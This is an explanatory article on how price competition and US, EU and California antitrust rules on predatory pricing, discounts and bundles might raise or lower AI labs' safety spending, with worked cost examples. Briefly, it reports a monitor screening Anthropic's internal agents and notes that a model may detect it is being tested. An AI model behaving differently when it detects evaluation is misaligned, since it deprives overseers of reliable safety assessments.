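# How Competitive Pricing and Antitrust Rules Affect AI Labs' Investment in Safety

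## How could the price of an AI model affect what its maker spends on safety?

AI labs are companies that build large AI models and sell access to them. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), and Google. They compete for customers, partly on price. Antitrust law, called competition law in Europe, limits how low a powerful firm may price, which discounts it may give, and what rivals may agree on. The labs also spend money on keeping their models from doing harm, and they mostly decide for themselves how much.

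It's an open question whether price competition, and the law that protects it, raises or lowers what AI labs spend on safety. No published study appears to measure how a pricing rule affects a lab's safety budget. The available evidence comes from company accounts, economic models and the record of other industries, and it is easier to judge with some idea of how a lab earns and spends its money.

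### What a lab sells and what it pays for

The most detailed account so far is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 before a planned public share sale. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, which is roughly a short word or part of one. Individuals can instead pay a fixed monthly subscription, and large businesses negotiate their own contracts. Businesses bring in much of the growth. Nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with the company, and about 250 spend $10 million or more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*.

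A lab's biggest expense is computing power, which it needs to train new models and then to run them for customers. The cost of running a trained model to answer queries is called its inference cost. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.29 billion and spent $8.95 billion on computing, of which $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the computing bill went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Labs also pay for salaries and for sales and marketing, which includes the cut that cloud companies take for reselling the model. OpenAI's accounts for 2025, which leaked to a journalist, show a similar pattern of spending but a much worse balance between revenue and costs. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing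 it*, reports revenue of $13.07 billion, a cost of revenue (probably mostly inference) of $7.5 billion, and research and development spending of $19.18 billion.

These figures do not list safety spending separately. Anthropic did not disclose what it spends on safety research in an earlier draft of its prospectus, but it told investors that this research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled people, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The closest public figure is a share of computing power. In one sample week in July 2026, safety work took up about 6% of Anthropic's research computing, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company calls the figure conservative because it counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work. The figure is also self-reported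 and leaves out staff and cash.

### Safety spending, fixed and per use

Safety spending here means the money, staff time and computing power a lab uses to reduce harm from its models, beyond what it would use only to make them more capable. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. Any total therefore depends a good deal on who decides what counts as safety spending.

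Some of this spending is a per-use safety cost, which grows with every query. For example, a lab may run each request past a classifier, a smaller model that looks for things like attempts to build a weapon. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic uses a monitor to screen every action its internal AI agents try to take. In August 2026, the monitor made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000 actions. Those agents work for Anthropic rather than for customers, but the cost of checking them also grows with use.

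Other safety costs are fixed, meaning they don't depend on sales. Testing a model for dangerous abilities before release costs the same whether the model later answers a thousand queries or a trillion, and so does research into alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue what its makers intend. Labs can't always plan when these costs will arise. Anthropic warns investors that it may discover a model's abilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

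A price can cover the costs that change with output without also covering fixed costs. Suppose a hypothetical lab sells tokens in units of a million. Each unit costs it $1.80 in inference and $0.20 in safety filters, so its average variable cost, meaning the costs that change with output divided by output, is $2. It also has fixed costs of $2.4 million a month, of which $0.3 million is safety research and testing and the rest is mostly training.

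| | Price $5 | Price $4, same sales | Price $4, sales up by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold in a month | 1.0 million | 1.0 million | 1.5 million |
| Revenue | $5.0 million | $4.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Variable costs ($2 a unit) | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Margin (revenue less variable costs) | $3.0 million | $2.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Fixed costs | $2.4 million | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
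| Profit or loss | +$0.6 million | −$0.4 million | +$0.6 million |
| Long-run average incremental cost | $4.40 | $4.40 | $3.60 |

In the middle column, the price is twice the average variable cost, but the lab still loses money because the price is below the long-run average incremental cost of $4.40 a unit, shown in the last row. This measure is the total cost of offering a product, including the fixed costs specific to it, divided by output. It falls to $3.60 when sales grow because the same fixed costs are spread over more units.

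Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, was about 85% in the first half of 2026, up from 12% a year earlier. That figure may overstate the room for safety work, because Anthropic books model development as research, outside the cost of revenue. OnlyCFO points out in *Anthropic's S-1* that more than 80% of the company's third-quarter revenue came from model versions released in the previous six months. A company that has to replace its product twice a year can't really treat development as a one-off cost. Counting half of research and development as a cost of revenue (OnlyCFO admits the share is arbitrary) would lower the half-year margin to about 55%.

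### Three channels from price to safety

**Thinner margins leave less money for safety.** The invented lab loses $0.4 million a month once its price drops to $4. Switching off its filters would save $0.2 million, and stopping its safety research and testing would save another $0.3 million, which would return it to profit. It could cut training instead, but training produces the model it will be selling in six months. Computing contracts are also hard to cut. The Indian Express reports that around 80% of Anthropic's commitments are either non-cancellable or payable whether or not the company uses the capacity. When revenue disappoints, a lab therefore has to save elsewhere, and safety work with no immediate effect on sales is an obvious candidate. This is an inference from the structure of the costs, not an observation of what any lab has done.

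A fairly serious objection to this is that labs have not been relying on their margins to fund their spending. OpenAI spent more on research in 2025 than it earned in total, and investors covered the gap. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* reports that Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June 2026. A price cut would shrink such a company's safety budget only if investors became less willing to fund it or managers started to manage for profit, both of which seem more likely after a stock-market listing. Lower prices can also bring in enough extra sales to leave the margin unchanged, as in the last column of the table.

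Computing power may limit safety research more than money does. Anthropic says it has too little computing power to meet demand, so a chip running a safety experiment could otherwise be serving a customer. When prices fall, the lab gives up less revenue by using that chip for safety research, but this effect is probably too small to outweigh a real squeeze on funds.

**Customers who can switch may reward safety or ignore it.** Five customers made up roughly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Muppidi and Hirsch note that many customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time. Competing for these customers gives a lab a reason to provide what they value, which may or may not include safety. Anthropic tells investors that inadequate safeguards could lead to safety incidents and reputational harm that hurt its business, according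 to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If customers leave after an incident, a lab has a financial reason to spend money on preventing one.

How much a model's price affects safety spending depends on whom the model could harm. Buyers will pay to avoid a model that deletes their files or leaks their data, but they have little reason to pay extra for one that won't help a stranger design a weapon, because the victims would be people who never bought it. Buyers also have trouble telling a safe model from an unsafe one. Anthropic concedes a "significant limitation" in its ability to assess a model that may detect that it is being tested, and customers have far less information than Anthropic does. The prospectus also includes a warning that a serious incident at any lab could damage the whole industry's reputation. A careful lab would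 then share the damage from a careless rival's accident, which weakens the commercial case for being careful.

The market data don't show which effect dominates. Vercel, a platform for software developers, reported that open models (which anyone can download and run) handled more than half of its text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there (Yeni Şafak, *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*). These figures suggest that customers switch models quickly and that some will pay much more for a model they prefer, but they don't show whether safety has anything to do with that preference.

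**Pressure to ship first shortens testing.** If a model earns most of its money in its first six months, time spent testing means lost revenue. A four-week delay uses up about 15% of a 26-week sales window, assuming that a rival's next release will close the window on a fixed date. Anthropic tells investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive and that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" who adopt no such constraints. It also acknowledges that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. Prospectuses list even unlikely risks, partly as protection against lawsuits, so these passages are evidence that the company sees the pressure, but not that it has given way to it. Labs do sometimes delay a release,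 as OpenAI did in late September 2026 after a new model had poor results in safety evaluations, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

When labs race each other, they compete more on quality and timing than on price, but price affects the race. When older models become cheap, a lab can still charge a premium for the newest one, which increases the reward for being first to release a new model.

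The channels can push safety spending in opposite directions, even within one company. Suppose a rival's price cut reduces a lab's profit margins just as its largest client, a bank, asks for proof of security testing before renewing its contract. The lab might well drop a long-term safety research project and expand the tests that the bank can see. Its total safety spending could stay flat, so that figure alone would not show that the work had changed.

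Likewise, a rule that kept prices up would widen margins, but it would also make winning the next release more valuable, and nothing would oblige the lab to spend the extra money on safety. If Anthropic divided an additional research dollar the way it divided its research computing in that July week, six cents would go to safety work. The marginal split could differ a lot from the average one, but the figure gives some reason to doubt that protecting a lab's profits would also protect safety.

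### What antitrust law controls

Antitrust law has two main branches. One covers agreements between separate firms, under section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 in the United States and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The other covers the conduct of one powerful firm acting alone, under section 2 of the Sherman Act and Article 102 of the treaty.

Antitrust law treats agreements between labs more strictly than decisions a lab makes alone. If three labs agreed to charge at least $4 per million tokens, that would be price fixing, which American courts condemn regardless of any benefits. Courts judge many other kinds of cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) warns that fear of liability can deter firms from useful cooperation that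 the law allows. It calls on the government to say clearly that labs may work together on safety as long as they don't share prices or business plans. A lab may double its testing period on its own, but whether labs may jointly promise longer testing or a slower pace is disputed.

The rules on single firms apply only to companies with a great deal of market power, which is the ability to keep prices above the competitive level without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. EU law calls a firm dominant if it has enough market power to act largely independently of its rivals and customers. EU courts presume dominance at a market share of about 50% and seldom find it below 40%. In the US, Section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits monopolising a market or attempting to, and courts generally require a larger share before they find monopoly power. Both the EU and the US allow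 a firm to be dominant but forbid it to use certain methods to shut rivals out.

It isn't obvious that any AI lab meets this description. Yeni Şafak observes that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has held the lead for long, and a firm whose customers could leave next quarter is hard to call independent of them. The answer could change if a court defined the market narrowly, say as models for writing software. It could also differ for companies that do business with the labs, such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which sell Anthropic its computing power, resell Claude and compete with Anthropic. Brookings points out that cloud services and advanced chips were already concentrated markets.

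So neither branch normally forbids a lab without market power from cutting its prices on its own. Antitrust law is meant to encourage price cuts like Anthropic's 20% cut to its Claude Opus models in September 2026. Buyers gain immediately, and rivals have to become more efficient or offer something better. A court that punished such a cut by mistake would make customers pay more to protect the seller's competitors. Even a dominant firm may usually lower its prices to win business. The exception is predatory pricing, where a firm prices so low that rivals leave or shrink, in order to gain or keep market power. Courts look for it largely by comparing the price with measures of cost like the ones in the table above.

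## When is a low price unlawful?

An ordinary price cut is hard to tell from a predatory one, because in both cases a firm lowers its price and its rivals lose customers. The firm's intent doesn't help much to distinguish them, since nearly every firm that cuts its price hopes to take business from others. American and European courts therefore compare the price with the seller's costs, but they use different measures of cost and differ in what else must be proved.

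### The cost rule of 1975

Until the 1970s, American courts had no settled test for unlawfully low prices and referred to "ruinous competition" or predatory intent. Lawyers often read *Utah Pie*, a 1967 Supreme Court decision about frozen pies, as allowing liability merely because a firm had meant to harm competition or had driven prices down. Areeda and Turner (1975), in *Predatory Pricing and Related Practices under Section 2 of the Sherman Act*, dismissed such standards as "empty formulae" and proposed a rule that a firm could apply using its own accounts.

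Areeda and Turner treated predation as an investment. The predator gives up revenue now in the hope of earning more once its rivals have gone. This makes sense only if it can outlast them and then keep prices high long enough to earn back more than it gave up. High prices tend to attract new firms, and another competitor may acquire even a bankrupt rival's equipment. Areeda and Turner concluded that predation was rare, and they worried more that a vague rule would deter firms from cutting prices at all.

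Areeda and Turner draw the line at marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. A monopolist that sells below marginal cost loses money on its last units and could immediately do better by selling fewer, so they would presume that it is trying to exclude rivals. When the price is at or above marginal cost, a rival loses more per unit than the monopolist only if the rival's costs are higher. Since company accounts rarely show marginal cost, they proposed average variable cost as a substitute. The Department of Justice's *Competition and Monopoly* quotes the resulting rule, under which a monopolist's price is conclusively lawful at or above "reasonably anticipated average variable cost" and conclusively unlawful below it.

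The word "anticipated" lets sellers rely on the costs they reasonably expect to have once production has grown. An AI lab that expected its inference costs to fall next quarter could probably defend a low price this way. Areeda and Turner allowed few other excuses. A newcomer may sell at a loss to introduce its product, but they would not let a monopolist do the same, or price below marginal cost to match a rival.

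Areeda and Turner knew that their rule would let some harmful pricing through. In one of their examples, a monopolist and a smaller rival have identical costs, but the rival has less capital. During a two-year recession, the monopolist drops its price to marginal cost, which is now too low to cover fixed costs, and the rival runs out of cash and closes. They would still permit the price, because a higher floor would also protect inefficient firms and courts would find it very hard to calculate. This concession matters more in AI, where fixed costs are so large, than in an industry where most costs vary with output.

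### Brooke Group and the need for recoupment

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993), the cigarette maker Liggett claimed that Brown & Williamson, a larger rival, was using rebates to wholesalers to sell generic cigarettes at a loss. Liggett said the aim was to force it to raise its own generic prices, which would protect the big companies' profits on branded cigarettes.

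The court set two conditions for anyone who sues over a rival's low prices. The prices must be below "an appropriate measure" of the rival's costs. The rival must also have had a realistic prospect of recoupment, which means recovering its losses later by charging higher prices. Under section 2 of the Sherman Act, this prospect must be a "dangerous probability".

Recoupment is difficult. Suppose a lab loses $0.50 on each of a million units a month for a year, or $6 million in all. To break even at the same volume, it would have to charge $0.50 above the competitive price for more than a year, because it would also need to recover the interest on its losses. New rivals would have to stay out of the market that whole time. Recoupment would have been even harder for Brown & Williamson, which had only 11–12% of the cigarette market, so most of the benefit of higher prices would have gone to other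 companies. The court calculated that to break even, every $1 it spent on predation would have had to produce around $9 in extra profits across the industry. Liggett lost on this point, even though the jury had found that the prices were below cost.

A court can dismiss a case early if entry is easy, if the market has many competitors, or if the accused firm lacks the capacity to serve its rivals' customers and can't quickly get more. The last condition could matter for AI labs, because a lab as short of computing power as Anthropic would struggle to take over a failed competitor's business. But entry into frontier AI is hard. Hemphill and Weiser also point out that a firm may recoup its losses indirectly, through a reputation for predation that deters competitors in other markets. For example, if a lab drove a newcomer out of coding tools, other firms might not challenge it in legal research.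 They say the Supreme Court had no chance to consider this theory in *Brooke Group*.

The cost condition creates an above-cost safe harbour: a court can't condemn a price as predatory if it is above the relevant measure of the seller's costs, whatever the seller's motives and whatever happens to its rivals. Even a price below cost is lawful if recoupment is unlikely, because customers then benefit from the low price without paying higher prices later. The U.S. Supreme Court gave two reasons for protecting above-cost prices. First, when such a price excludes a rival, it is usually because the seller has lower costs, which competition is supposed to reward. Second, in the remaining cases, judges have no practical way to stop harmful price cuts without also discouraging useful ones.

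The size of the safe harbour depends on which costs count. The court in *Brooke Group* didn't decide this, because both sides had accepted average variable cost. According to Hovenkamp, the federal appeals courts generally use either that measure or marginal cost, and only the Eleventh Circuit uses average total cost, which includes fixed costs. Hemphill and Weiser think plaintiffs still have some choice of measure. The choice could decide a case against an AI lab, because average variable cost leaves out the cost of training the model.

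### Two thresholds in Europe

European law judges low prices against two thresholds, average variable cost and average total cost. Both come from *AKZO* (1991), in which a large chemicals company had threatened a smaller rival and then offered low prices to that rival's customers. The Court of Justice held that a dominant firm's price is predatory if it is below average variable cost, reasoning that the firm loses money on every such sale and can have no economic purpose except to eliminate competitors. A price between average variable cost and average total cost is predatory only if it is part of a plan to eliminate or reduce competition.

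The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) restate these thresholds and say that a price above average total cost "cannot be regarded as predatory". The Commission adopted them on 3 September 2026 and withdrew its 2009 enforcement guidance, according to its *Application of Article 102 TFEU* (2026). They took effect 30 days after their publication on 9 September, according to Bernitsas' *European Commission Adopts Its First Guidelines On Exclusionary Abuse Of Dominance* (2026). The guidelines don't bind courts, and the Commission may depart from them if it gives reasons.

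When a price falls between the thresholds, a firm's internal documents can decide the case. The Commission may prove a plan to eliminate competitors with emails, presentations and meeting notes, or with threats the firm made to them. It may also infer a plan from how long the losses lasted, how large they were and whom the low prices targeted. If an executive at a dominant firm in Europe wrote that a price was meant to "finish off" a newcomer, the message would create a serious problem for the firm. In most American courts, the same message would make no difference if the price was above average variable cost.

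The Commission doesn't have to prove recoupment either. In *France Télécom* (2009), a case about cheap broadband, the Court of Justice held that a low price could be abusive without proof that the company could win back its losses, though the Commission may still treat that possibility as relevant evidence. American law requires this proof because the U.S. Supreme Court sees the harm as the high prices that follow predation. The Court of Justice is also concerned about losing a competitor from a market where competition is already weak.

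Under the guidelines, the European Commission may use average avoidable cost instead of average variable cost. This is the cost per unit that a firm would have saved by not making the extra sales. It includes the cost of any capacity the firm had to add to serve the customers it won with a low price, so a lab that rented a new data centre for this purpose would probably have to include the rent. The Commission may also replace average total cost with long-run average incremental cost, which leaves out costs that the firm would have had anyway.

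In 2019, the European Commission included development costs when it assessed whether the chip designer Qualcomm had priced below cost, and the EU's General Court upheld the approach in 2024. The Commission reasoned that an equally efficient competitor in a research-driven market has to recover its development costs as well as its small variable costs. AI models fit this description fairly well, although inference makes their variable costs higher than those of most software. The Commission has also been willing to spread development costs unevenly over a product's life. For a model that earns most of its money in its first six months, the way those costs are spread could determine whether a price late in its life counts as below cost.

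### California's broader statute

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, forbids selling a product below cost for the purpose of injuring competitors or destroying competition (Unfair Practices Act, Business and Professions Code section 17043). The Act counts overhead such as rent, interest and executives' salaries as a cost, so its threshold is closer to average total cost than to average variable cost.

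The Act doesn't require the seller to have market power, and a state appeals court held in *Bay Guardian v. New Times Media* (2010) that it doesn't require recoupment. Liability depends heavily on the seller's purpose. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court ruled that the seller must want to injure competitors or competition, and that knowing a low price will hurt them is not enough. The Act also lets a seller match a competitor's lawful price in good faith, a defence that Areeda and Turner would have denied to monopolists.

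The hypothetical lab from earlier shows how much these laws differ. Its average variable cost is $2 a unit, and its average total cost is $4.40 a unit when it sells a million units a month. Because the lab sells only one product, $4.40 is also its long-run average incremental cost. The table assumes that the lab has enough market power for the American and European rules to apply.

| Price per unit | US federal law, in most courts | EU law | California's Act |
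|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | Unlawful if recoupment is likely | Predatory | Unlawful if the purpose was to injure rivals |
| $4.00 | Lawful | Predatory if part of a plan against competition | Possibly unlawful if the purpose was to injure rivals |
| $5.00 | Lawful | Not predatory | Lawful |

Under any test that includes fixed costs, whether the $4 price is above cost depends on how many units the lab sells. If the price cut raises sales to 1.5 million units, average total cost falls to $3.60 and the price is above cost, but if the cut attracts no new customers, the same price is below cost. The lab therefore can't be sure that its price is lawful without predicting how customers will respond. An average-variable-cost test avoids most of this uncertainty, but it allows prices that contribute nothing to fixed costs.

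### Can a price above cost still exclude a rival?

*Stopping Above-Cost Predatory Pricing* (Edlin, 2002) makes the strongest criticism of the safe harbour, arguing that a monopolist often doesn't need to lose money to get rid of a newcomer. In one of its examples, a small airline called Vanguard began offering low fares between Kansas City and Dallas. American Airlines matched them, cutting its prices by more than 25%, and added flights. After Vanguard gave up the route, American raised its fares and reduced its flights. The Department of Justice sued, but American won without a trial because the court found that its prices had stayed above its variable costs.

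Areeda and Turner recognized that a monopolist could cut its price to average cost for a while, drive out a newcomer and then raise the price again. They called this result "not a happy one" but chose to allow it because they could find no workable way to control such cuts. Edlin objects that the harm occurs before any price cut, because newcomers who expect one won't enter, so customers don't get even the temporary low price.

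He proposes that if a newcomer offers a substantial discount, say 20%, a monopolist with significant advantages over it should not be allowed to respond with large price cuts or major product improvements for 12 to 18 months. This would give the newcomer time to recover the cost of entering. It would also give the monopolist a reason to charge less from the start, because it couldn't cut its price much once a newcomer arrived.

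In *Why Above-Cost Price Cuts To Drive Out Entrants Are Not Predatory*, Elhauge (2003) replies that the freeze would mostly help inefficient firms. An inefficient newcomer would leave as soon as the freeze ended, so customers would get no lasting benefit. A newcomer that was as efficient as the monopolist, or soon would be, could survive an above-cost price cut and would enter anyway, so the freeze would only delay a price war that would have benefited customers.

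To test both arguments, suppose a dominant lab has total costs of $5 a unit and charges $10, and customers buy a million units a month whatever the price. A newcomer can enter by spending $4 million. Its costs are $7 a unit, and it would charge $8, which would win half the customers if the dominant lab didn't react.

Without a freeze, the dominant lab can respond by cutting its price to $6.50. It still makes $1.50 on each unit, so its price is above cost by any measure, but the newcomer would lose $0.50 a unit by matching it. If the newcomer foresees this, it stays out, and customers keep paying $10.

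With an 18-month freeze, the newcomer earns $1 on each of 500,000 units a month, or $9 million in total, which is more than the $4 million it spent to enter. Customers save $18 million. The dominant lab could also prevent entry by lowering its price to $9.30 in advance. The newcomer would then have to charge $7.44 to offer a 20% discount, and at a margin of $0.44 it would earn slightly less than the $4 million it needs. Customers would save $0.70 on every unit for as long as the threat of entry lasted, and nobody would spend money on a second, less efficient supplier. So far, the example supports Edlin's argument.

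The freeze raises production costs, because half of the units cost $7 to produce when the dominant lab could have produced them for $5. This adds $18 million to the $4 million cost of entry, so customers and the newcomer together gain $22 million less than the dominant lab loses. In month 19 the dominant lab can cut its price to $6.50, drive the newcomer out and go back to $10. Edlin concedes that the overall effect on welfare is ambiguous, and he defends the rule mainly because it benefits consumers.

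Suppose instead that the newcomer's costs are also $5. The dominant lab can't push it out without selling at a loss, so if there is no freeze, both firms stay and competition lowers the price to, say, $6. The newcomer makes $1 a unit and recovers its entry cost in eight months. Under the freeze, half the customers pay $10 and half pay $8.

| Over 18 months | Newcomer's cost $7, no freeze | Newcomer's cost $7, freeze | Newcomer's cost $5, no freeze | Newcomer's cost $5, freeze |
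|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the newcomer enter? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Average price paid | $10 | $9 | $6 | $9 |
| Customers' total bill | $180 million | $162 million | $108 million | $162 million |
| Cost of production and entry | $90 million | $112 million | $94 million | $94 million |

The freeze saves customers $18 million if the newcomer is inefficient and costs them $54 million if it is efficient. These figures depend on the invented prices, and assuming fixed demand leaves out the benefit of extra sales at lower prices. Still, the example illustrates why Edlin's rule works best when a dominant firm has a real cost advantage and would otherwise face no challenge, and why Elhauge's objection is strongest when newcomers can match the dominant firm's costs.

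The hardest case is a newcomer whose costs start high but would fall to $5 after a year or two of growth. Elhauge argues that such a firm would generally enter without protection, since its later profits would repay its early losses. This assumes that investors are willing to wait, as OpenAI's have been so far. If funding became scarce, a promising lab could fail for the same reason as the rival in Areeda and Turner's recession example, and a temporary freeze would look more attractive.

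Elhauge also doubts that a reactive price cut is good evidence of market power. Airlines have large shared costs, and even in a competitive market they may recover more of those costs from passengers who will pay extra for a direct flight. A newcomer that serves only those passengers can undercut the established airline without being more efficient, and the established airline must cut its own fares or lose revenue that supports the rest of its network. AI labs may price similarly. If business customers pay for most of a model's training and other users pay little more than the cost of inference, a rival could target the business customers alone. An established lab that cut its price in response would be defending its ordinary business, whether or not it was dominant.

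Neither the United States nor the EU has adopted Edlin's rule. Elhauge notes that a European court held some selective above-cost price cuts unlawful in 1996, but under the European Commission's new guidelines such cuts cannot be treated as predatory. Separate tests apply to discounts that depend on how much a customer buys or whether it also buys from rivals.

Edlin's freeze would also be hard to apply to AI. A court would have to decide when entry began, and Elhauge shows that every answer creates a problem. If the freeze starts with the newcomer's first sale, the dominant firm can cut its price just beforehand. If it starts when the newcomer begins planning, it may run out before the newcomer sells anything. Product changes are a bigger problem, because a lab like Anthropic replaces its models about twice a year. A dominant lab could get around the freeze by releasing a slightly different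 model at a lower price. Edlin would also bar major improvements, but over 18 months this could keep a lab from releasing about three generations of models.

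## How do volume discounts affect rivals and their safety spending?

A cut in the list price reaches every customer, but a discount usually comes with a condition, and the condition can hurt a rival more than the lower price does. A quantity discount depends on how much the customer buys, and a loyalty discount depends on the share of its needs that it buys from one seller. A bundle offers two or more products together for less than they cost separately. Hovenkamp (2006) observed that after *Brooke Group* made ordinary predatory-pricing claims very hard to win, challenges to low prices moved to other theories and often targeted conditional discounts.

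Volume discounts, loyalty discounts and bundles can all lower costs. A large order costs less per unit to negotiate and bill, and a lab that knows next year's demand can plan how much computing power to rent. Loyalty makes a customer's orders more predictable, and a bundle saves the expense of a second sale. Judge Gould (2007), in *Cascade Health Solutions v. PeaceHealth*, noted that even street vendors give a discount to someone who buys a drink with a hot dog. Such vendors have no market power to protect, so most bundles probably have innocent explanations.

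### The price a rival has to match

Suppose a customer needs 100 units and has to buy at least 60 of them from an established seller (the incumbent). The list price is $10, but the incumbent takes 15% off the whole order if the customer buys all 100 there, for a total of $850. The 60 units alone would cost $600 at list price, so to match that total, a rival must supply the other 40 for $250, or $6.25 each. If a unit costs $7 to supply, the incumbent's average price of $8.50 is above cost, but a rival with the same costs would lose $0.75 on every unit it sold.

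The European Commission uses the same arithmetic in its 2026 guidelines. It takes the $150 discount the customer would lose by switching, divides it by the 40 units the customer could realistically switch, and subtracts the result from the list price. The Commission calls those 40 units the contestable demand, and the final figure depends heavily on how many there are.

| Units the customer could move | Most a rival could charge for them | Price per unit | Could a rival with costs of $7 match it? |
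|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $50 | $2.50 | No |
| 40 | $250 | $6.25 | No |
| 50 | $350 | $7.00 | Only just |
| 60 | $450 | $7.50 | Yes |
| 100 | $850 | $8.50 | Yes |

The incumbent still earns $150 after costs on the whole order. But it would have earned $180 by selling 60 units at list price, so winning the last 40 lowers its profit by $30. If the discount applied only to units above 60, a rival would only have to match a price of $8.50. This is why the Commission worries more about discounts that apply to every unit, starting with the first.

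It's hard to say how much of its AI use a typical customer could move to a rival. The Commission lists several reasons why customers may have to keep buying from one seller, including their own caution, technical requirements and rivals' lack of capacity. All of these could apply to a bank that has approved only one lab's models while computing power is scarce. But the rapid shift towards open models on Vercel suggests that many software developers can move most of their use within months. For them, the example belongs near the bottom of the table, where the discount is ordinary competition.

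### Bundles and the PeaceHealth test

PeaceHealth ran three of the four hospitals in Lane County, Oregon. It provided at least 90% of some complex treatments there, such as heart surgery, which its only competitor, McKenzie, didn't offer. In 2001 PeaceHealth offered to charge the insurer Regence 85% of its list rates if PeaceHealth remained Regence's only preferred provider, or 90% if Regence added McKenzie for ordinary care. Regence left McKenzie out. A jury later found that PeaceHealth had attempted monopolisation, and McKenzie won $16.2 million in damages.

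The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, threw out that verdict because the trial judge hadn't asked the jury to compare PeaceHealth's prices with its costs. The appeals court's test subtracts the discount on the whole bundle from the price of the product that faces competition. If the result is below the seller's average variable cost for that product, a jury may find the bundle exclusionary.

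Gould illustrates this with a firm that charges $5 for conditioner and $3 for shampoo, or $5.25 for both. Subtracting the whole $2.75 discount from the shampoo's price leaves $0.25, less than the $1.50 it costs the firm to make. A rival that makes only shampoo couldn't survive even if it were somewhat more efficient than the firm, although the bundle sells for more than its $4 cost. PeaceHealth had wanted the court to compare only the bundle's total price and cost, a test this discount would have passed. The court also declined to ask whether the particular rival was efficient, because a seller knows its own costs but usually not its competitors'.

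Other American courts may decide such cases differently. In *LePage's* (2003), the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld a verdict against 3M over its bundled rebates without requiring proof that any price was below cost. Crowell & Moring's *PeaceHealth An Evolutionary Step in the Antitrust Analysis of Bundled Discount* describes the resulting split between appeals courts.

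The *PeaceHealth* test doesn't require recoupment, since a firm that profits from its bundle has no loss to recover. Economists Incorporated's *The PeaceHealth Standard for Bundled Predation and Recoupment* objects that the firm still gives up profit it could have earned without the bundle, and that the strategy makes sense only if the firm recovers that profit later. In the shampoo example, the firm earns $1.25 per customer instead of $4. The objection seems economically sound, but a court applying it would have to estimate what the firm would have charged without the bundle, which is harder than measuring its costs.

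### When the price isn't the main problem

In *ZF Meritor LLC v. Eaton Corp* (2012), the Third Circuit considered loyalty discounts on a single product, transmissions for heavy trucks. Eaton had a monopoly and signed contracts of at least five years with all four North American truck makers. To get rebates, each truck maker had to buy a set share of its transmissions from Eaton, and these shares ranged from 70% to 97.5%. ZF Meritor, Eaton's only significant competitor, calculated that the contracts limited it to 8% of the market and that it couldn't survive on less than 10%, so it decided to dissolve.

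Eaton had never priced below cost and argued that it therefore could not be liable. The Third Circuit agreed that a price-cost test applies to single-product discounts, including volume and loyalty discounts, when price is the "clearly predominant mechanism of exclusion". But Eaton's contracts also contained non-price terms. Two of them let Eaton cancel if the truck maker missed its target, and two required the truck maker to remove competing products from its catalogue. Every truck maker needed Eaton as a supplier. The court therefore judged the contracts under the rule of reason and upheld the finding of liability.

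ZF Meritor's transmissions needed frequent repairs, and its average prices were higher than Eaton's. But it had introduced a new kind of automated transmission to North America in 2001, about three years before Eaton fully released one. So the contracts held back a firm that charged more but was ahead on an important feature, which is roughly the position of a lab that spends more than its rivals on safety.

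If the incumbent in the worked example offered only its 15% discount, an American court would probably compare the average price of $8.50 with the $7 cost and find the discount lawful. It might decide otherwise if the incumbent also threatened to stop supplying the 60 units that the customer can't get elsewhere.

### Intel and the European rules

The central European case, against the chip maker Intel, took 15 years. In 2009 the European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion, partly for giving loyalty rebates to computer manufacturers. It also objected to payments Intel made to manufacturers to delay or halt products containing rivals' chips, according to A&O Shearman's *Loyalty rebates*. The Commission presumed that the rebates were harmful but also ran an as-efficient competitor test, which determines whether a rival with the dominant firm's costs could match its price without a loss.

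The EU's General Court upheld Intel's fine in 2014. Three years later the Court of Justice sent the case back because the General Court hadn't examined all of Intel's arguments about the test, as Competition Intelligence's *Court of Justice dismisses European Commission’s appeal against General Court’s judgment* (2024) explains. The General Court then found errors in the Commission's analysis and annulled the fine in 2022. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment and confirmed that judges must examine any argument that could invalidate the Commission's conclusions from the test, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment by the General Court* (2024).

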